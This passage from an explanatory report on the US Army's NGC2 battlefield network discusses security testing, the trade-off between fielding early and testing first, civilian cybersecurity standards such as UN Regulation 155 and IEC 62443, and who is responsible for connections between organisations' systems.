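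Some secrecy makes sense, because a list of unfixed flaws would help an enemy. The Army could still publish how many applications have passed a full assessment, how long vendors take to fix serious flaws, and whether an independent red team has managed to move from one application to another. Congress can also press for proof. A December 2025 version of the annual defence bill would have withheld half of NGC2's development money until the Army showed that the system works (The Washington Times, 2025).

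### Fielding early or testing first

Army leaders think delay is the greater danger. In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), Army Secretary Dan Driscoll says the biggest risk to national defence is "not moving fast enough". Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division tested NGC2, told reporters that taking the finished platform apart for security scans "would take forever". General Christopher LaNeve welcomed failures in the desert because the Army could drop whatever did not work.

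They have a good argument. GAO puts the average time to deliver a major weapon at over 12 years, long enough for much of its software to become obsolete. Chiulli found NGC2's flaws within months of the contract, when few soldiers depended on the system. Flaws in the B-52 programmes may not be found until after production has begun.

However, early use reveals some problems much better than others. Soldiers will complain about a tablet that overheats, but they won't notice an intruder copying their positions. In the tests that GAO reviewed in 2018, operators mostly failed to notice the testers. Early fielding therefore improves security only if the Army also has skilled testers attack the system and somebody has the authority to hold back a part that fails.

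Scanning applications one at a time can also miss flaws in how they interact. Each may pass, yet one may accept false data from another through the shared layer, much as the Mars Polar Lander's software acted on a misleading signal from legs that were working normally. Testing every combination is impossible. If each of 40 applications gets an update every two weeks, the platform changes 20 times a week on average, and no red team can attack the whole system that often.

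A workable compromise would be to scan every update automatically, attack the whole platform at fixed intervals, and give new applications few permissions until they have undergone such an attack. The Army could also wait for the results before equipping more units, but its plans leave limited room for this because it hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032. Welch expects later units to have less time to get used to NGC2 than the first two divisions had, according to DefenseScoop's *GAO warns information gaps could hinder Army’s battlefield network modernization plans*.

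AI makes the risks on both sides of this dispute more serious. In July 2026 the DoW Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, described a commercial AI model that had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities and written attacks on every major operating system and web browser. The watchdog warned that an adversary with such a model would outpace the Pentagon's ability to detect and respond. That would endanger an army that takes months to approve a security update, as well as one that connects applications nobody has examined. The Army can at least use similar models to search an application for flaws before connecting it.

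### What the rules ask for

The Pentagon wants all its IT organisations to adopt zero trust by 2027. In 2025 it issued guidance for the operational technology that supports weapons, such as the equipment that supplies a base with power. GAO reported in July 2026 that separate guidance for the weapons themselves was still to come.

Civilian rules vary by industry:

| Rule | Who has to act | Main demand | Status in late 2026 |
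|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Vehicle manufacturers | A certified process for managing cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and approval of each vehicle type | Covers all new cars, vans, lorries and buses in the EU since July 2024; the US does not apply it |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Carmakers and their suppliers | Security work from first design to scrapping, with a written division of tasks between customer and supplier | Voluntary, but manufacturers often use it to meet Regulation 155 |
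| IEC 62443 | Owners, service companies and makers of industrial equipment | Separate zones within a plant, and protection for each connection between zones | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it; the part for owners dates from 2024 |
| DO-326 (ED-202 in Europe) | Aircraft manufacturers | Evidence that a digital attack will not make the aircraft unsafe | In use for certifying aircraft |
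| EU Part-IS | Airlines, repair companies, air traffic services and others | Management of information security risks that could affect flight safety | Fully applicable since February 2026 |

Most of these rules apply to one product or one organisation at a time. A carmaker can get approval for a car, and a plant owner can show that the plant meets IEC 62443. But an attacker may move from one organisation's equipment to another's, as in Poland, where nobody had set requirements for the router's administrative interface. A weakness in a shared standard, like the one in TCAS, may also fall outside every manufacturer's responsibility.

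Some rules do cover relationships between organisations. ISO/SAE 21434 requires customers and suppliers to agree in writing who does what, and Part-IS requires organisations to identify connections that expose them to one another's risks. But an airline that identifies a risky connection to a repair company can't search that company's network or order it to replace a password.

### Who answers for a connection?

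Sheh and colleagues warn that as organisations link their systems, attackers can find paths that the owners don't know about. They add that outside closely integrated sectors such as defence, users often don't get the information they need from the companies that developed their equipment.

NGC2 should be an easier case because one army owns it, but each of its four layers has its own programme manager. Anduril leads work on the shared data, and Anduril and Lockheed Martin each lead the installation at one of the first two divisions. If a spoofed drone reports a false position, the radios could deliver the report intact, the data layer could store it correctly, and an application could plot it at the reported position. Every manager could then show that their own layer worked, even though the commander sees a vehicle that isn't there. Somebody has to be responsible for the whole path from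 the sensor to the screen, and the Army can appoint that person because its managers share a chain of command.

Separate organisations have no common superior. The search team's drones might belong to a rescue service and its crewed aircraft to a charter company, while a contractor owns the maintenance laptop. For each connection, they would need to agree on:

- what data and commands may cross it, including during maintenance
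- who can cut it at once, without waiting for the others' consent
- who keeps the logs, and where
- how soon each must tell the others about a break-in or a lost device
- who pays for updates and tests

Even when a contract covers these points, someone needs to test whether the promised protections work. Testers should start inside one organisation's equipment and try to reach another's, for example by going from the contractor's laptop to the charter company's aircraft. The rescue service can't authorise that alone, so the owners need to agree to joint tests before they connect their systems.
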